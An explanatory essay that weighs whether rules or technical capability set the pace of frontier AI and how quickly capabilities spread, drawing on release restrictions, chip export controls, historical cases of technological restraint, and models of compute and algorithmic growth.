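# Whether governance or technical capability sets the pace of frontier AI, and how quickly new capabilities spread

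## Background: two kinds of speed and the ways AI is restricted

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them. The pace of the frontier is how fast those systems improve over calendar time. A capability spreads, or diffuses, when something one developer can already do becomes available to others. People disagree about how much rules can affect either speed. Some think AI advances as fast as technique, chips and money allow, so a rule only changes who gets there first. Others think rules can slow AI, as they have slowed other technologies before.

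A decision by the AI company Anthropic illustrates the disagreement. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it was withholding from the public a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. One of these flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, which Anthropic expected others to have before long.

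Restricting the release may have settled who had the capability for a few months without slowing the field. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and a risk report from the company describes heavy internal use for coding and generating data, both of which go into building later models. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the hacking skill had come from general improvements that every other laboratory was pursuing, with no special training in cybersecurity. In the same column, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would catch up in bug finding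 in about six months.

So the decision affected how capabilities spread. It slowed the frontier little or not at all, except through whatever revenue and user feedback Anthropic gave up by selling to fewer customers.

### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need compute, data, algorithmic insights and skilled people. Compute means both the computing operations that train and run a model and the chips that perform them. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to train.

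The model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. During training, the developer shows the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever its output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. In post-training, staff prepare the base model for use by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This takes less compute but a lot of human labour. Developing a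 leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Compute also matters after training. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more compute on every question but lets them solve harder problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to this extra compute at the time of use. This complicates any rule that counts only pre-training operations.

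The inputs can partly substitute for one another. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. But a developer that buys many chips also needs the skill to keep a training run going across all of them, so money alone is not enough to reach the frontier.

### Open and closed models

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can be used only through its developer's service. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, has weights that anyone can download. Many people call these models open source, but the term is loose because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

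*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels: fully closed, staged access, access through a hosted application, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The developer loses much of its control once the model can be downloaded. While the model stays on its servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, refuse requests, fix faults and cut off customers. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards.

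Publishing weights also lowers the cost of acquiring a capability, because a newcomer pays only to run a model, not to train one. Without the weights, a newcomer can try replication, which means independently building a model with the same capability, with or without a published recipe. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it requires a stronger model to copy from, but it can spread a capability from a closed model to many others.

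### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Much of the argument about restrictions depends on a distinction that the policy researcher Helen Toner drew in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A policy can aim at the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do (a frontier target), or at a set level of ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid (a fixed-capability target). The frontier costs more to reach each year, while any given level of ability costs less and less once somebody has reached it.

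Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain both movements with one small model. A developer invests i dollars in training. The price and quality of chips turn the money into a number of operations, b = f_h(i). The state of algorithms turns the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time because chips and algorithms improve. The investment needed to reach a fixed performance p therefore falls, which brings more and more developers within reach of an old capability. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed investment i also buys a better model than it did the year before, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead while other developers reach the leaders' earlier level. They can do so only if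 performance can still improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader on a task like that has almost no room to improve further.

Suppose a laboratory spends $400 million on the first model that can exploit a certain class of software flaw, and the cost of matching it halves each year, to $200 million after one year, $100 million after two and $50 million after three. If a government inspects every training run above $150 million, its inspectors see the original model and any that match it a year later. From the second year on, they miss every developer who trains a model with that hacking skill and nothing more ambitious. They still see the frontier, because by then the leaders are spending $400 million or more on something better. The rule therefore works as a way to know what the most advanced systems can do, but it works for less than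 two years as a way to keep the hacking skill out of criminal hands.

The government could lower the threshold to $25 million in the fourth year and about $12 million in the fifth. Successive cuts would bring in more companies, then universities, then private individuals. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that government oversight of ever-smaller developers would be both difficult and undesirable. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of leading chips.

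Delay can still be useful against a fixed capability. Toner favours limited delays because they lengthen the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She objects to plans that rely on containing the capability indefinitely.

Slowing the frontier also delays the spread of capabilities. A dangerous capability that requires a very strong model will most likely appear first among the largest investors in compute, so a rule that really slowed them would delay both when the capability first exists and when its price begins to fall. A rule that only slows spread does not change when the capability first appears.

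### Kinds of restriction

Six kinds of restriction come up often in the debate. They act on different things, and most mainly affect how new capabilities spread.

| Restriction | What it acts on | Which speed it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or delayed publication | Algorithmic insights | Spread, and pace where laboratories build on each other's findings |
| Staged release | The date on which each group of users gets the model | Spread |
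| Access for vetted users only | Who may use the model, and with which safeguards | Spread |
| Chip export controls | Compute in the countries concerned | Spread to those countries, and pace if a leading developer is among the buyers |
| Government approval before release | Whether and when a finished model goes out | Spread, and pace only if the rule also covers training or internal use |
| Agreed pause | The training of more capable models | Pace |

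Withholding publication is the oldest of the six practices, and companies often do it to protect trade secrets rather than for safety. In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, rivals who lack the method have a lower f_a until they find it or something as good. An export control instead lowers f_h for the buyers it covers, who pay more for the same operations or go without.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends considering two forms of staged release. In the first, a developer gradually gives more customers access while keeping the model on servers where the developer can update or shut down every copy. In the second, the developer offers the model as a service, studies what people manage to do with it, and publishes the weights later if the risk looks minimal. Publishing the weights ends the staging, because the developer can no longer restrict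 access to a smaller group.

Vetting gives users different access depending on who they are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September covers one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with a different level of safeguards. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access, with filters that block less of their work. A developer can keep vetting users for as long as it likes, but this limits who has a capability only until somebody else offers it without vetting.

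Government approval, in the strict sense, means that an agency can refuse permission. In June 2026, President Donald Trump took a milder step by signing an executive order that asks developers to let federal agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the testing is voluntary. Even a binding version would leave developers free to use their models internally if it applied only at release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced the model's limited release, and a laboratory waiting for a permit could do the same.

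An agreed pause is the only entry in the table aimed directly at the pace of the frontier. It also depends the most on rivals, since each has to believe that the others have stopped. Toner suggests that controls in chip firmware might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China, after much more technical work. Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage. Chatham House reported that the two governments had said in May 2026 that they would reopen talks on AI safety, which had been on hold since 2024. Capabilities would still spread during a pause, because followers below the limit could keep catching up and existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper.

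### What a lag measures

To tell whether any of these restrictions worked, researchers need to measure how far followers are behind. They usually use the lag, which is the number of months between the first model to reach a capability and the first model of some other kind, such as open-weight or Chinese, to reach it. Reaching a capability can mean passing a particular test or attaining a score on a general scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI builds the ECI by combining results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* charts the lag for each leading open-weight model, counting how many months earlier a closed model had reached the same ECI score.

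Suppose a closed model scores 140 in January and the first open-weight model to match that score appears in July. The lag is six months. If the closed frontier gains 12 points a year, it reaches 146 by July, so the gap is six points. Epoch AI reports both lags in months and gaps in points, and one can change without the other. If a rule halved the speed of leaders and followers alike, the gap would stay at six points, but the lag would grow to twelve months because gaining six points would now take a year. If the rule slowed only the leaders, the followers would gain on them and the lag would eventually shrink. A change in the lag can therefore come from a change in how quickly capabilities spread or in how fast the frontier advances.

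## The argument that capability sets the pace, and the replies to it

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to have a comparable model before long. Many people reason the same way about AI as a whole, and some about technology in general. Set out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. Several developers are able to take the next step.
2. Each of them gains by taking it first.
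3. The ideas they need are already half known, so several groups tend to find them at about the same time.
4. Stopping one developer therefore leaves the rest to carry on.
5. Law moves more slowly than technique, so rules rarely catch all the developers in time.

If all five are true, a restriction changes who takes the step but hardly changes the date.

The bluntest defenders of the argument are the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. It argues that physics and economics fix the order in which technologies arrive, since nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. People can put barriers in the stream, but these "will only delay the inevitable". This is a large concession, because most proposals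 to restrict AI are proposals for delay, and the argument leaves open how long the delay might be.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe is so simple. If one company held back, others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast", and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. His one exception was that denying those countries chips and chipmaking equipment might slow them for a few years. By September he wanted developers to slow down too, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls on them to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His earlier claim that rivals would be "nearly as fast" leaves room for some delay.

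### Simultaneous discovery

Barnett and colleagues cite three near-simultaneous inventions as evidence that technologies appear soon after they become possible. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for almost the same telephone. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran his in Britain.

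Scholars have collected cases of multiple discovery for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to the writer Brian Potter, whom (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes. Merton also noticed that people had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon itself since at least the early nineteenth century. He concluded that multiple discovery is normal and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

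The legal scholar Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, gives several reasons for simultaneous invention. A new demand sets many people to work on the same product. A sudden fall in the price of an input, such as batteries, makes old ideas practical for everybody at once. Most inventions are small steps, so each is likely to come soon after the one before. Physics also limits the number of ways to do a thing. These reasons fit AI rather well, because the leading laboratories chase the same customers, buy similar chips and have read much of the same research. But Lemley also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's point that simultaneous invention depends on wide access to shared knowledge. When people guard knowledge closely, few are in a position to invent. So the third premise describes a condition that laboratories can change by publishing less.

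A list of striking coincidences also cannot show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy looked for studies that counted all the discoveries in a field, including those made only once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten before they were finished. Structural biologists deposit nearly every finished protein model in one databank, usually before publication, so their discoveries are unusually easy to count. Several teams had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first amounted to about 0.02% of successful applications.

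Those are small numbers for what Merton considered the normal pattern. He argued that single discoveries are multiple discoveries that somebody forestalled, which the historian John Hedley Brooke describes as among the more plausible of his arguments. Once Darwin publishes, nobody else spends years working towards natural selection, so the second discovery is never counted. Clancy accepts that this makes rediscovery very hard to measure, but he also finds that important problems attract far more people. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. A model that can find flaws in every operating system is the kind of goal that attracts many people, so the premise is probably much safer for the main advances in AI than for an idea picked at random.

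### "Eventually" and "at the same date"

Suppose the original discoverer drops an idea, and the chance that somebody else publishes it is p in each year. The chance that nobody has published it after n years is then

(1 − p)^n

If p, the yearly chance that someone else finds the idea, is 2 or 3%, the range Clancy considers plausible for ordinary papers, the chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years is between 54 and 67%. For an important idea he tries a p of 10%, which lowers that chance to 12%. But even at 10%, the chance that nobody has found it after six years is 53%. So even if a discovery was bound to come, it could have taken most of a decade longer without its discoverer.

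The formula assumes that p stays constant, but it may not. Clancy therefore also looks at periods when politics kept scientists apart. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research subjects drifted further apart every year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans worked on much less. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, and asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer, before he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on that kind of problem.

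Technologies can also go unbuilt long after they become possible. The parts of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, as Potter recounts in an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In AI, early funding and hardware favoured programs built from explicit logical rules, and this could have delayed neural networks by decades.

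Barnett and colleagues give an AI example that points the other way. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is very quick in the history of technology, but slow compared with the six months that Alex Stamos expected open-weight models to need to catch up with Mythos Preview at finding bugs. If the supply of chips determined the earliest possible date, anybody able to limit that supply could have delayed it.

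Clancy compares human knowledge to a tree whose trunk is robust and whose twigs could easily have grown elsewhere. In this comparison, the arrival of a model that could find old flaws in software was part of the trunk, while the laboratory that built it, the year and the safeguards were twigs. A good deal of policy is about details of the second kind. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago makes a related objection to Mechanize. He rejects total determinism and thinks that people can achieve differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones.

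### Few developers and scarce inputs

Stopping one developer delays a discovery less when more developers remain. Suppose ten equally good groups are working independently on a discovery that each would take ten years on average to make alone, with the same chance of success every month. On average, one of them will make it within a year. If a government stops one group, the average wait grows by about six weeks. With only two groups, the average wait is five years, and stopping one adds another five.

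By the same calculation, a rule that halves the speed of every group doubles the wait, whether there are two groups or ten. The fourth premise leaves this case out. "Stopping one leaves the rest" is an argument against restricting a single developer or country, and it applies to a rule that binds all of them only if one also claims that no such rule is possible.

Real laboratories are not independent, so the delay shrinks if the stopped group's staff and chips move to its rivals, and grows if those rivals had been learning from its published work.

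When a technology needs scarce physical inputs, fewer developers can build it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but the controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent. The core techniques are well known, hostile states can match the frontier within months, and publicly available models are a few months behind it at most.

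This seems to contradict Amodei, who thought that withholding chips could slow autocracies for a few years, but much of the disagreement arises because they address different questions. Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly concerned with whether criminals can get hold of a capability that already exists, and Amodei with which countries can build the most advanced systems. As Toner argued, chip controls are far better suited to limiting which countries can build those systems than to keeping existing capabilities from criminals, because only frontier development requires very large numbers of leading chips. The argument that capability sets the pace is therefore much weaker for the frontier, which few can reach, than for older capabilities. The two sides still disagree about how quickly a determined state can match a new model with the chips it has.

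### Who gains by being first

The second premise is not purely economic, because laws decide part of what a developer wins by being first. Patents are one example. Lemley suggests that they may speed invention mainly by making inventors afraid of losing a race, since the winner's patent can shut the loser out. Legislatures can also shrink the reward for being first, through liability, taxes or conditions on sale. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that technology follows money and regulation shapes where the money is, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He also doubts that the companies should regulate themselves, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

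Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to that proposal, according to Karpf. Their responses are weak evidence of what they would do, but a company can want to be first in a race and still prefer that everyone go slower. The argument that capability sets the pace depends on developers acting only on the wish to be first. Even if rivals want to slow down, they may not trust one another enough to do so.

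### How slow is the law?

The fifth premise has plenty of support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He notes that AI could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure for making the US government slow. They also think this slowness makes executive orders and emergency powers tempting, because a president can use them alone. So the premise is truer of legislation than of government action in general.

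The argument also assumes that a technology may go ahead until somebody stops it. Where developers must wait for permission, a slow agency greatly delays them. Most rich countries regulate new medicines this way. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were dying and the market was huge, vaccine makers had to put their products through trials before they could sell them. If a law required approval before training a large AI model, slow regulators would delay the frontier even if they worked no faster than they do now.

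### Technologies that people held back

In work he describes as unfinished, Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, lists many technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought they were inevitable. His candidates include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of cost and worries about risk, and Vietnam War weather-control programmes, which treaties ended. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The Soviet Union dropped an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

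The researcher Katja Grace raises another objection to the idea that nobody can prevent progress. She argues that if money, cheap inputs and friendly rules can speed up a technology, then less money, more expensive inputs and hostile rules should be able to slow it down. Supporters of the idea may mean only that nobody can stop a technology completely. Grace replies that this may be true, but slowing it a lot would usually be enough.

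Three cases show restraint working in quite different ways.

Vaccines against strep A are the grimmest example of a technology slowed by rules. The bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year, yet a safety rule at the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s, holding up the work for about three decades. The case is good evidence that rules can slow a technology, but it doesn't support the claim that they slow the right ones.

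In genetic engineering, scientists restrained their own work, for a much shorter time. In 1974, soon after they had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until somebody had looked into the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with guidelines, which still prohibited some experiments. The field was small, most of its members depended on public grants, and hardly anybody was making money from the technique yet. Work resumed under the new rules, and the biotechnology industry developed within a few years.

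The aeroplane had far more commercial and military promise. The Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk in 1903, but according to Lemley their machine did not work very well, and Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better ones. The Wrights then used patent lawsuits to delay those rival planes by more than a decade. The dispute ended in 1917, when the US government, which needed aircraft for the First World War, pressed the manufacturers to share their patents. Courts enforcing patent law, which was not written to slow aviation, had held back a valuable technology until the military urgently needed it.

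### Profit and military advantage

Defenders of the argument reply that most abandoned technologies promised little. Barnett and colleagues apply this reply to two famous cases. The United States could nearly give up building nuclear power plants because coal, oil and gas did much the same job for a similar price. Human cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against the argument. They argue that the real test is a technology that offers quick and overwhelming gains, such as nuclear weapons, and that attempts to prevent such technologies fail. They expect AI to be such a technology because it could raise productivity in almost every field.

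This is a good reply to some of the cases on Maas's list, because a government that declines to build a bad aircraft has not shown much restraint. But people usually judge how promising a technology was after somebody has abandoned it. Maas warns that historians easily mistake a decision to hold back for a discovery that the technology would never have worked, and that projects nobody built leave fewer traces than finished weapons. The reply also risks being circular, because if every technology that people managed to stop counts, for that reason, as one without overwhelming advantages, no case could count against the theory.

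Nuclear weapons support the argument less than they appear to. By Maas's count, states undertook or seriously considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. Nobody prevented the first bomb, but treaties, alliances, cost and the difficulty of enriching uranium kept the number of nuclear powers well below the number of countries that had considered becoming one, despite the bomb's enormous military value.

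The prospect of large profits doesn't prevent regulation from delaying new medicines. The first company to sell an important drug can make billions, but it still waits years for permission. An early start is worth most when rivals are about to sell the same thing, so a rule that makes every company wait removes much of the pressure to release early.

In every failure that Barnett and colleagues list, a government was trying to stop people from copying an invention that already existed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and the policy collapsed within about five years as the software spread over the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan credit courts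 and the executive branch with rolling back those encryption rules, so politics also played a part. These cases are strong evidence that a capability is hard to contain once somebody has it, but weak evidence about whether a government could have delayed the first printing press or could delay the next AI model.

Maas acknowledges that this history does not make AI easy to restrain. Restraint was easier in the past when a working product was distant and uncertain, with nothing to sell in the meantime, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public found the technology repellent. He judges that these conditions are absent or weaker in AI. AI companies earn money from every intermediate model, and several of them are at or near the frontier. Slowing them would also impose visible losses on an existing industry, whereas the Asilomar biologists gave up only experiments they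 had not yet done. The historical record shows that a valuable technology can be slowed, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will be.

### Institutions, adoption and friction

A third group accepts that AI may improve very fast but argues that its effects will lag behind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They use "technological determinism" for the opposite belief, that superintelligence will sweep away human and organisational obstacles. Mechanize's determinism is mainly about what people will invent, so a reader can accept much of it and still agree with Kapoor and colleagues about how quickly those inventions will change society.

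In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger lives. The consultant Neely, in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026), relates one of their examples from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

Ordinary offices have a milder form of the problem. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives at a manufacturer, a bank, a consultancy and a software company all tell him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. They also describe new political infighting and arguments across the company about how to coordinate the work. These are anecdotes from firms that adopted AI aggressively.

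This position is about adoption, rather than the pace of the frontier or, strictly, the spread of capabilities from one developer to another. Adoption comes after spread. A hospital, for example, may have had access to a model for years before it changes how its doctors work. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence about whether a rule could slow the frontier. It is also poor protection against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational change.

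The policy writer Anton Leicht links adoption back to progress at the frontier. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, he argues that fast progress creates three kinds of friction that slow further progress, much as an overheating body cools itself by sweating.

One is strain inside the laboratories. A company whose product suddenly becomes popular has to hire marketing, legal and reliability staff, and managers to oversee them, and it may lose the culture that produced its breakthroughs. Leicht considers this the smallest effect.

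Another is competition for chips. The supply in any year depends largely on decisions made years earlier, so every chip that serves customers is unavailable for research. If an AI agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs roughly four times the computation. Better algorithms lower the cost, but Leicht thinks customers with important work will keep paying for the most capable and expensive models.

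The last is public anger. Riots followed when machines quickly replaced hand weavers, while farming shed its workers slowly enough for them to move to cities and find other jobs. Leicht expects rapid job losses from AI to cause a political crackdown that slows both deployment and development. If he is right, the premise that law moves slowly needs correcting, because fast technical change is one of the things that makes governments act.

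Unlike Kapoor and colleagues, Leicht makes a claim about the pace of the frontier as well as about adoption, and so far the frontier's record counts against him. Mollick describes strain inside companies and, in the same passage, capabilities that are rising ever more steeply. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which betting markets had not expected until 2035. Leicht named developments that would prove him wrong, including AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's heavy internal use of Mythos Preview for coding, weeks before any customer had it, is a step in that direction. The friction he predicts may still arrive late, since voters and power companies react more slowly than software does, but by the end of 2026 it had appeared inside companies and had not slowed the frontier.

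## What drives the frontier, and where a rule could slow it

Whether a rule could slow the frontier depends on what drives it. The two drivers that researchers have measured best are compute and algorithms, and their effects multiply. A developer with ten times the chips and a training method that needs a third of the operations can get results that would once have taken thirty times the chips. Researchers call the combined quantity effective compute.

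### How fast compute and algorithms grow

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite that estimate and add their own series for OpenAI's compute, which grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. They took the company's research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI had used, what they cost and how heavily it used them.

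Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, according to Epoch AI data cited in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025). Most of the rest has to come from higher spending, which would perhaps need to triple each year. At that rate, a $1 billion training budget would reach $81 billion in four years, so compute growth may well slow even without a rule.

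Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Peter Barnett cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared language models of different dates and sizes. They found that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year, which amounts to about a threefold improvement in algorithms. Using a different method, Whitfill and colleagues estimate an improvement of about 3.5-fold a year. Both figures include all gains that compute cannot explain, such as those from better training data.

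### From compute to longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

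The model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the state of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing g for the growth rate of each quantity (strictly, of its logarithm), this means

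g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

So if experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms end up improving half as fast too. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves after a short adjustment. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so a given percentage rise in experimental compute has almost the same effect as an equal percentage rise in training compute.

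The result holds only if γ stays constant as models grow. To test this, the researchers compared models that differed in compute but not in method, using two families that come in several sizes, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally would, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores. Once each combination of model and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, which spanned about a ten-thousandfold range of compute. Meta had trained its small Llama models on as much text as its large ones, far more than is an efficient use of compute. Correcting for such inefficiencies raised the figure to 95%.

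The fit is good, but it supports only half of the theory, the link from training compute to longer horizons when algorithms stay the same. It cannot show that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute, because the experiment deliberately held them fixed.

The same slope gives the 3.5 estimate for algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3 times a year. With γ at 0.45, effective compute must grow almost fourteenfold a year to produce that. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.5 for algorithms. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the close match with the earlier estimate of 3 supports the result less than it appears to.

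Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. They forecast a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on that trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the work remains when the slowdown starts. The researchers also tried a curve with diminishing returns to compute, which fitted their data slightly better. Under that curve the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

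### Halving the growth of compute

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added in February, at about 12 hours after a correction. If the frontier was at 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon would have to grow 10.4 times, or double about 3.4 times, to reach a working month of about 167 hours.

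At seven months each, those doublings take 24 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. If a rule halves the growth of compute from the start, each doubling takes 14 months and the milestone arrives in April 2030, almost two years later.

The seven-month trend no longer describes recent progress. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated from an enlarged set of tasks that the doubling time was 196.5 days (6.5 months) since 2019, but only about 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. At the faster rate, the horizon reaches a working month in the summer of 2027. Halving compute growth then delays it by only a little over 14 months, to the autumn of 2028, because the same proportional cut causes a shorter delay when progress is faster.

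The faster trend also fits the model poorly. If the horizon grows in proportion to compute, its growth can speed up by half only if compute growth does too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a different explanation. It attributes the acceleration in three of its four capability measures to reasoning models. The model treats algorithmic progress as a smooth return on experiments, so it can't account for a new kind of method that suddenly gets more capability from each operation.

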